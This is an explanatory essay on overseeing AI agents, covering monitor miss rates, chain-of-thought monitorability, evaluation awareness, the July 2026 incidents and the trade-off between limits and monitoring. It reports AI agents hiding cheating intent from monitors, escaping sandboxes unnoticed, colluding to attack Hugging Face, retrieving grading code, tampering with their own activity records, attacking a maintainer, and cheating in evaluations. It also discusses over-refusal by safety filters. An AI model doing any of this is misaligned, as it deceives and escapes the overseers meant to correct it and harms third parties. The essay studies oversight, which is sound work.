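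The company can instead plant harmful actions in a copy of its systems, where they do no damage, and count how many the monitor catches. If it plants 100 and the monitor catches 90, the true miss rate could be from about 6% to 17%. Even a monitor that caught all 100 could have a miss rate of up to 3%. The monitor would have to catch all of about 300 planted actions for the company to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

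Planted cases are useful only if they resemble real ones. In the auto mode tests, the two stages missed 17% of the real cases but only 5.7% of the synthetic ones. The comparison is imperfect because the real cases involved agents doing more than the user had asked, while the synthetic ones involved leaking data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could also be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Still, a company that relied on the synthetic test alone could underestimate its monitor's miss rate by a factor of three.

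OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current activity, and has people try to defeat the system. Blockchain News reports that in initial tests, an earlier OpenAI monitor caught every interaction that employees had separately reported and some that they had not. But employees can only report misconduct they notice, so this result gives little evidence of how well the monitor catches misconduct that is hard to notice.

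### Too few reviewers and too little time

Even a good monitor cannot remove the scarcity and delay that Carlsmith described. If the company reviewed a random 10% of actions, there would be a 73% chance that nobody checked any of the three actions in a three-step harmful plan. A monitor that checked every action, missed each harmful one 10% of the time and made its misses independently would miss all three in only one plan in a thousand. In practice its misses are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes it miss the first step may also make it miss the other two.

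More automation makes the shortage of reviewers worse. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that agents now delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent produces more work to check. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* suggests that review is becoming the bottleneck as AI speeds up coding. A company that doubles its agents without improving its monitors also doubles its false alarms.

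The company can reserve human review for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the company's agent would take 8,000 irreversible actions a day. The twenty reviewers in the original example could check less than 1% of all actions, but they could check all 8,000 of these before the agent took them. However, almost all of them would be harmless, and Anthropic's testers performed badly in that situation. A classifier should therefore pick out the suspicious ones first.

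A monitor's delay depends on the stage at which it checks the AI's work. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. In half an hour, the company's agent takes nearly 21,000 actions. A review after completion can help the company repair damage and find the cause, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion. Auto mode checks a command before it runs, and Anthropic's conversation classifiers check an answer while the model is still writing it. False alarms are more disruptive when the check happens earlier, because they interrupt work that was going well.

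The damage from a late response is also growing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring after Claude agents reached live computer systems during tests. Anthropic also strengthened the sandboxes that confine the agents, rather than relying on faster monitoring alone.

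### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The best public figures on cost come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations based on a written set of rules. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this pair increased the computing cost of running the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

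Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the original pair of classifiers with a single one that judged each part of the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more than the previous generation. They then put a smaller model in front, which passed about 10% of conversations to the larger classifier. This and other efficiency improvements reduced the cost to 28% of the previous generation's. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it read every conversation.

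The team therefore replaced the small model with a probe. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system cost 3.5% as much as the previous generation. If that generation still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new system would add about 0.8%, or roughly $8,000 on a monthly bill of $1 million.

Refusals improved much less than the cost did. The new system refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation, measured on real traffic. Comparing the new rate with the earlier figure of 0.38% makes the improvement look much larger. Their two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. All these rates include justified refusals as well as mistakes, so at 0.05%, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly refuse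 at most 500 of them.

These classifiers have a relatively easy task because they look for a few subjects that most users never mention. Auto mode has the harder task of judging whether an ordinary command goes beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly flags 0.4% of commands even with two stages. Computing costs may also be higher for agents, because a monitor that reads long reasoning and file changes processes much more text than one that reads a question and an answer, and it often needs to be a capable model to understand that text.

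### How much of the work anyone oversees

A monitor cannot catch actions that bypass it, so monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to check whether a developer's monitors cover every setting where the developer uses agents internally, as well as whether they would detect a rogue agent. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal traffic, and that the rest came from custom or local setups. For the company's agent, 0.1% would be 1,000 actions a day. If all of them came from one engineer's unmonitored machine, an agent could do harm there unnoticed. Coverage can also fail by accident. If somebody switches off a monitor for testing and forgets to switch it back on, the lack of alarms will look the same as good behaviour.

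Anthropic's study of its customers' agents measured a looser kind of oversight. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. The figures are rough because Claude made these classifications from individual actions and could not see checks that customers carried out elsewhere. A person counted as involved may also give the agent very little attention.

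The same study found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That may be true, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the work, and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. A user who interrupts often for these reasons could still overlook a security problem.

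Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have intervened less because it needed less help. They may also have been watching less closely, and the number of interventions is not enough to separate the two explanations.

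In September 2026 Anthropic went further and said it would publish measurements of three things: how much AI research is done by AI, how the company divides its computing power, and its oversight of its internal agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* defines this oversight as the ability to monitor what agents do on the company's systems and to intervene. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could look for agents missing from the company's coverage figures, which nobody can do from published percentages.

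## Checking whether monitoring still works on more capable models

A miss rate applies to one monitor watching one model. If the company with the software agent switches to a more capable model, the same monitor may catch fewer harmful actions, and the company won't find out until it repeats its tests. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect whether a model is misbehaving from the information it receives. In 2025, most evidence suggested that monitorability was good but fragile. By December 2026, the newest models were measurably harder to monitor.

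### Why written reasoning was informative

A language model does a fixed number of sequential steps of calculation for each token it produces. To solve a problem that needs more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues relied on this when they argued in 2025 for reading the chain of thought. If a task is hard enough, some of the reasoning has to appear in text, and breaking into a well-defended computer system is usually hard.

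Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI rewards its models for results and tries not to supervise the reasoning that produced them. A model trained this way has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning, because what it writes there doesn't affect its reward. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable but also to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Pachocki concedes that monitoring a model's reasoning can miss bad tendencies that the model can act on without reasoning.

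Two experiments from 2025 show how monitoring a model's reasoning can fail. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a coding model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. But a model can use a hint without much reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about plans that take many steps.

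Developers can easily break the rule against grading the reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had done so while training several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this conclusion. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused him about releasing those models.

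### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three kinds.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt in a way that may alter the answer, for instance by adding a hint | Whether the change affected the answer |
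| Process | Set a problem with more than one possible route to the answer | Which route the model took |
| Outcome-property | Set a task on which the model may misbehave, for instance by cheating | Whether it did |

The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, needed a score that a monitor could not raise simply by flagging everything. It adapted one that multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. If *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the basic score is

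*g* = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *f*)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags actions by coin toss scores 0.25. The company's first monitor, which misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, scores 0.89. A monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions and flags 10% of harmless ones would score the same but raise ten times as many false alarms, so the score is better for comparing models than for choosing a monitor to install.

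Monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning, at the scale OpenAI was using in 2025, did not materially reduce monitorability. Giving a weak monitor more time to reason helped it monitor a stronger agent, especially if it could read the agent's reasoning.

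Developers can make monitoring work better by restricting the size of the model. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. However, the longer reasoning takes extra computing power each time the model runs.

*Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open...*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that of the three kinds of test, only outcome-property tests measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. At best, an intervention test shows how well a model reports what influenced it, and a process test shows how fully it spells out its steps. A model could do well on both and still leave out a fact that a monitor needs. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and a better way to exclude intervention cases dominated by random noise (*Open Sourcing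 Monitorability Evaluations*), so outsiders can now check and extend the tests.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested detection more directly by having an agent try to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When the agent was GPT-5, letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors often caught it from its actions alone.

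METR also compared the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Models with longer horizons were better at both monitoring and escaping notice. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent succeeded. If the company moves to an agent with twice the time horizon and keeps its old monitor, the ratio doubles. Upgrading both would keep the ratio steady, but a developer whose agent is already the most capable model has no stronger model to monitor it with.

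Monitorability can also change during training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, where the reward does not depend on how readable the reasoning is. This training can improve monitorability at first, probably because the model settles into narrower and more predictable patterns of reasoning. With longer training, monitorability often levels off or declines, even as the model becomes more capable. A developer who tests only an early version could therefore overestimate or underestimate the monitorability of the finished model.

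### Why the newest models are harder to monitor

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could rely on the chain of thought less and less, though it was still critical for studying the company's newest models. This was a significant admission because he had described the method as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment techniques work.

One cause he gives is how people now use reasoning models. An agent's reasoning is interleaved with messages to people, exchanges with other AIs and tool calls. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, because customers will read the messages and a command may delete something. This supervision makes it harder to keep all training pressure off the agent's reasoning.

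Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated it as reassuring that models found this hard. UK AISI later asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to leave the content out, so the test shows that they can do this, but not how often they do it unasked.

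The remaining cause Pachocki gives is that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. UK AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond about six minutes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

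This weakens the argument from necessity. A hard task still requires written reasoning, but fewer tasks are now hard for the most capable models. Planning a theft of data also requires facts about the target, so mathematics may not be a good guide to it, but an operator can no longer assume that a plan of moderate difficulty will appear in the text. The evidence also gives some support to limits on pretraining loss, since a better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

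UK AISI then tested whether agents could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unidentified newer model code-named DERWENT.

The 45% figure excludes episodes in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of episodes overall. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the public version should refuse more often. But refusal depends on the model's aims, and monitoring is supposed to work even when those aims are bad, so 45% is the more relevant number for judging the monitor. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions, which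 suggests that a stronger sandbox makes escapes easier to detect as well as harder to carry out.

Taylor and colleagues, whose technical report accompanies UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), had expected some of this decline to be slower. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had already warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. That report drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities.

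凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI found a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Neither company gains commercially from saying so, which makes the findings more credible. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

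Competition could make the problem worse. Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* describes how leaked news of design changes to OpenAI's models briefly made the outlook for readable reasoning seem worse than it was. Pachocki hurried to correct the misunderstanding, because a company that believes its rival has given up readable reasoning has less reason to keep its own.

### Models that suspect a test

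Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

This matters because developers estimate how often a model misbehaves by testing it. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 episodes and finds no serious misconduct. If suspecting a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if it does, and the model suspected a test in 960 of the episodes, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. With no misconduct in those 40, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. This is the pessimistic interpretation, since a model that considers whether it is being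 tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way.

Training seems to encourage what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee its work when nothing in the task mentions this. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities. Knowing how the scoring works can help a model earn higher rewards in this kind of training. Metagaming appeared in tests of ability and in games as well as in tests of alignment, so making safety tests more realistic would probably not eliminate it.

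Models that know they are being monitored can also give the monitor less evidence. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. The company with the software agent could try to keep its monitor secret, but a model that has read about AI safety will expect one. Rathi and Radford suggested filtering this knowledge out of the training data.

Evaluators can count how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested. They would have a harder problem if the model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

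### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic found such a case in Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. It uses two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer *V*, turns a list of internal numbers *x* into a description in words. The other, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for reducing the difference between

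*x* and *R*(*V*(*x*))

A description that leaves out something important produces a poor reconstruction, so the verbalizer learns to include more of what the numbers represent. In an audit before the release of Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

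Unlike a linear probe, which can find only the kinds of harm in its training examples, this tool can reveal something nobody thought to look for. But its training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable, and a description can help the reconstruction overall while containing a false detail. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods, which takes time that an operator won't have when an agent is about to run a command.

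Lindsey says that translating a model's internal activity into text works well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it, and that some of these monitors already run on models in use. They are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and Lindsey's team has shifted towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. An operator can reasonably use these tools to decide which cases deserve a closer look, but if they find no problem, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

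Pachocki also hopes to train monitors that use a model's internal activity along with its chain of thought. He mentions "confessions", in which a model reports on its own conduct, as work in this direction. However, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and the models often described what they had done as allowed. A model that has convinced itself that a shortcut is legitimate may not confess to it. Pachocki describes a similar problem in training, where a model under pressure to reach very hard goals can learn to adjust its well-meaning reasoning to permit whatever those goals require.

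His other hope is to understand how different training objectives and ways of reasoning affect monitorability, and then to adjust them. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report an experiment of this kind. They add a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning *C* is informative about its output *Y*. The measure is mutual information:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

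Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer with 95% confidence, about 0.29 bits remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.71 bits of information about the answer.

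The method needs no monitor during training, which avoids teaching the model to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable because of training to shorten it, training against a monitor, or further training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not become less monitorable.

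These results are encouraging, but researchers had damaged the three models on purpose, and reversing known damage may be easier than reversing a decline caused by general progress. The reward also doesn't rule out a private code, which can be just as informative about the answer as plain English, and it can't recover reasoning that a model no longer needs to write down. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress in general.

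### The incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 tested oversight outside the laboratory, although both began as evaluations. In one, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

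The attack involved 700 agents, so monitors had hundreds of chances to raise an alarm, but it went ahead anyway. A likely weakness is that a monitor reading one agent's log at a time sees only that agent's part. Posting a short note looks harmless until someone compares it with notes from hundreds of other agents. The company with the software agent would have the same weakness if it ran many copies and gave each its own monitor.

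Pachocki notes that the agents avoided manipulating people but clearly did not refrain from other actions outside their task. An evaluator who had tested only for manipulation would have missed those actions. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

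That last detail is the most worrying for anyone who relies on monitoring, because agents that can change how an evaluation runs may also be able to change what a monitor records. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in altering it, so the chain of thought still helped explain what had happened. But to stop an attack, someone has to be reading the chain of thought at the time and be able to cut the agents off. OpenAI could cut off its own agents, while Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems.

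In the other incident, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to give them the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, they used that access against real targets.

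UK AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time and reconsidered how it designs them before resuming most of its work around the end of September. The addition of real-time monitoring suggests that in July nobody at the institute was watching closely enough to step in during a run. The maintainer could refuse the code, but had not agreed to take part in a test and could not see the model's reasoning.

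The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model did not attack less often when it was told that the target was a real person with no part in the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Its stated judgement therefore predicted its behaviour poorly. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be because they suspected a test.

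Both organisations had assigned agents to attack computer systems, which makes trouble much more likely than in an ordinary company. But they are also among those that know most about monitoring AI, so an ordinary company should not assume that its own staff would have noticed sooner.

### A safety case that relied on human oversight

Google DeepMind had made a similar assumption explicit in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people and also understand its own situation. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model fell short on at least one of these.

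The standard for stealth depends on the further premise that people working under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that is true, an AI under similar oversight would have to be unusually stealthy to cause such harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined this argument. DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies. DeepMind had instead briefly claimed that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees, which the reviewers called an intuitive analogy.

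They also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change that nobody was trying to hide got past the ordinary checks and reached a system with a great deal of power.

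The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest because it doesn't meet their definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike does meet it, and one clear case is enough to refute a claim that such harm cannot happen. But one case doesn't show how often ordinary oversight fails, which a developer would need to know to estimate the risk. In Anthropic's test, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that ordinary oversight may fail often.

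The reviewers raise two further problems that grow with the model's ability. The first is that the safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and one of these, understanding its own situation, makes an AI more useful, so the developer is actively working to supply it. The reviewers want the case to state what observation would make it invalid. The second problem is that a model already in use could weaken a company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff rely on it too heavily, and leave an opening for its successor. Testing only the new model would not reveal that its predecessor had already damaged the monitor.

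The review was itself limited, since the team spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with DeepMind. The team could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model. The reviewers praise DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly enough for others to find the gaps. Most developers' public justifications are less explicit, so outsiders cannot tell whether they rest on the same untested premise.

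### Signs that a monitor is losing its value

An operator can look for signs that monitoring has become less effective before an incident reveals it. Most signs appear only when someone compares the new model with the old one on the same tasks.

| Sign | What it may mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solves harder problems with no written reasoning | It can plan more without leaving a trace | Give every new model the same set of timed problems |
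| The monitor catches fewer planted actions | The agent has outgrown the monitor | Run the old and new agents on the same planted tasks |
| The agent writes less when it knows about a monitor | The monitor's presence is reducing the evidence | Run the same tasks with and without telling the agent |
| The reasoning mentions graders and tests more often | Good conduct in tests is weaker evidence | Compare conduct when the agent does and doesn't mention a test |
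| The reasoning no longer predicts the answer | The text has become detached from the real calculation | Remove or change a step and see whether the answer changes |

Comparing how many planted actions the monitor catches is the most direct check, but small tests can mislead. If the company plants 100 harmful actions for each agent, the monitor might catch 90 from the old agent and 80 from the new one. Even if the monitor were equally good at catching both agents, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With 500 planted actions for each agent, the same ten-percentage-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

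A shrinking advantage from reading the agent's reasoning is harder to interpret. If a monitor that reads the reasoning catches barely more misbehavior than one that sees only actions, the reasoning may have become uninformative, or the actions alone may be enough to reveal the misbehavior, as METR suspected with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The operator can tell which by checking both monitors' catch rates. If both are high, the actions are enough, but if both are low, neither monitor is working.

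The number of alarms can mislead in the same way. If alarms fall by half after an upgrade, the new agent may be behaving better or escaping notice more often, and the log looks the same in both cases. The company should record whether the monitor or someone else discovers each incident first. If customers begin to report deleted files that the monitor never flagged, the company should immediately reduce the agent's access, then find out why the monitor missed them.

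## Dividing effort between limits and monitoring

A company that cuts an agent's access after its monitor fails is falling back on a limit. It could have spent more of its safety budget on limits from the start, or more on monitoring so that it needed the fallback less often. The argument for putting the money into monitoring has seven premises:

1. Limits give up useful work.
2. Limits are coarse, so they block harmless actions along with harmful ones.
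3. Limits go out of date as AI improves.
4. Rivals can ignore limits, so whoever accepts them falls behind.
5. Monitoring can adapt to kinds of harm that nobody foresaw.
6. Monitoring produces information about what a system is doing.
7. Monitoring improves as AI improves, because AI can do much of it.

If these are right, a developer who already uses both strategies should put the next dollar or engineer-hour into oversight.

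Several writers have argued for parts of this. Carlsmith argues that recognising harm as it happens is easier than foreseeing all of it. Commenters raised the worry about rivals when Trazzi and Yampolskiy presented their built-in limits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the largest share of it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They favour auditing and monitoring as ways to keep control of AI, and recommend "investing in defensive applications rather than attempting to restrict the technology itself".

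Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on a prediction that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist and Khan describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, so the prediction looks shaky in fields where an agent can do a lot of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would also spend much of the money on measures other than limits and monitoring, such as stronger computer security in hospitals and schools and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

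### The cost in useful work

Removing a model's hacking skills also makes it worse at repairing software. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this may mainly hurt defenders, since a determined attacker can train another model.

Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that capability control also worsens performance more generally. Safety training often makes a model somewhat worse at other tasks, which researchers call the alignment tax. Developers usually use the same stage of training to teach a model to follow people's intentions and to withhold dangerous abilities, so it is hard to tell which causes the loss. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of it comes from capability control, because models often refuse harmless requests, which looks more like the effect of a safeguard than a failure to understand what the user wants.

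Nobody has tested this conjecture directly, and it supports the argument for oversight less than it seems to. Siddiqui and colleagues count filters on requests and answers as capability control, but a filter that blocks a chemistry student's homework question is a form of monitoring. Some of the alignment tax may therefore come from the strategy the argument recommends. Limits also vary greatly in how much they reduce a system's performance. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* had no measurable effect on unrelated tests, whereas a cap on memory weakens everything a system does.

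Other kinds of monitoring also reduce the amount of useful work an AI system does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the extreme case, where a person has to approve every action. They expect that the person will end up approving actions without properly checking them, or that the product will lose to a less safe competitor.

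Agents might plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A developer who keeps an agent's reasoning readable so that people can monitor it may therefore have to accept a less capable agent, which is a form of capability restraint.

### Whether coarseness is a fault

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password, to show why limits are coarse. The attacker might use a model to read social media profiles, choose a target and write a friendly email. None of these tasks is harmful in itself, and a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. A limit strict enough to stop the attacker would therefore also block legitimate marketing emails.

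This is a good objection to limits on the model, but it also applies to many monitors. A monitor that reads one request at a time gets the same innocent email. If the attacker spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models, no single provider sees the whole plan. Narayanan and Kapoor propose filtering email and strengthening browsers, which protects the victim without restricting or watching the AI.

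The coarseness of limits can also be an advantage. Anthony Aguirre, who proposed hard caps on computing power, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that limits should be as unambiguous as possible so that others can verify and enforce them. A country can check far more easily whether a rival has exceeded a set number of computing operations than whether it has used AI responsibly. Similarly, an engineer at a company can test a rule that an agent may never delete a customer's database, whereas a rule against unreasonable deletions requires someone to judge each case.

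### Ageing and competition

Limits go out of date, most obviously when better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call government attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat the policy. They also think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a restriction would gain only a few months.

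But monitors go out of date as well, and the newest models are already harder to monitor than earlier ones. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports more than twenty ways current oversight could deteriorate. It warns that some of this could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. A developer has to keep testing whichever strategy it chooses, so a comparison of the two should include the resources this testing takes.

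Whether rivals can undermine a limit depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If the company with the software agent stops the agent from deleting databases, the company's customers are safer whatever other companies do. A limit meant to prevent a catastrophe that any developer could cause is much more vulnerable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, notes that a state risks falling behind if it slows down alone. It concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify what other countries are doing.

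Carlsmith thinks people often exaggerate this problem. In an essay on restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. One country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it gets there first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither races, the eventual risk is 10%.

Suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared world at 75 and extinction at zero. (These values are invented, but the percentages are Carlsmith's.) If the rival races, getting there first is worth 50 and letting the rival win is worth 20, so the country should race too. If the rival holds back, racing is still worth 50 but holding back is worth 67.5, so neither country gains by racing alone.

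Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a government that assumes its rival will race may cause the race it fears. However, Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless.

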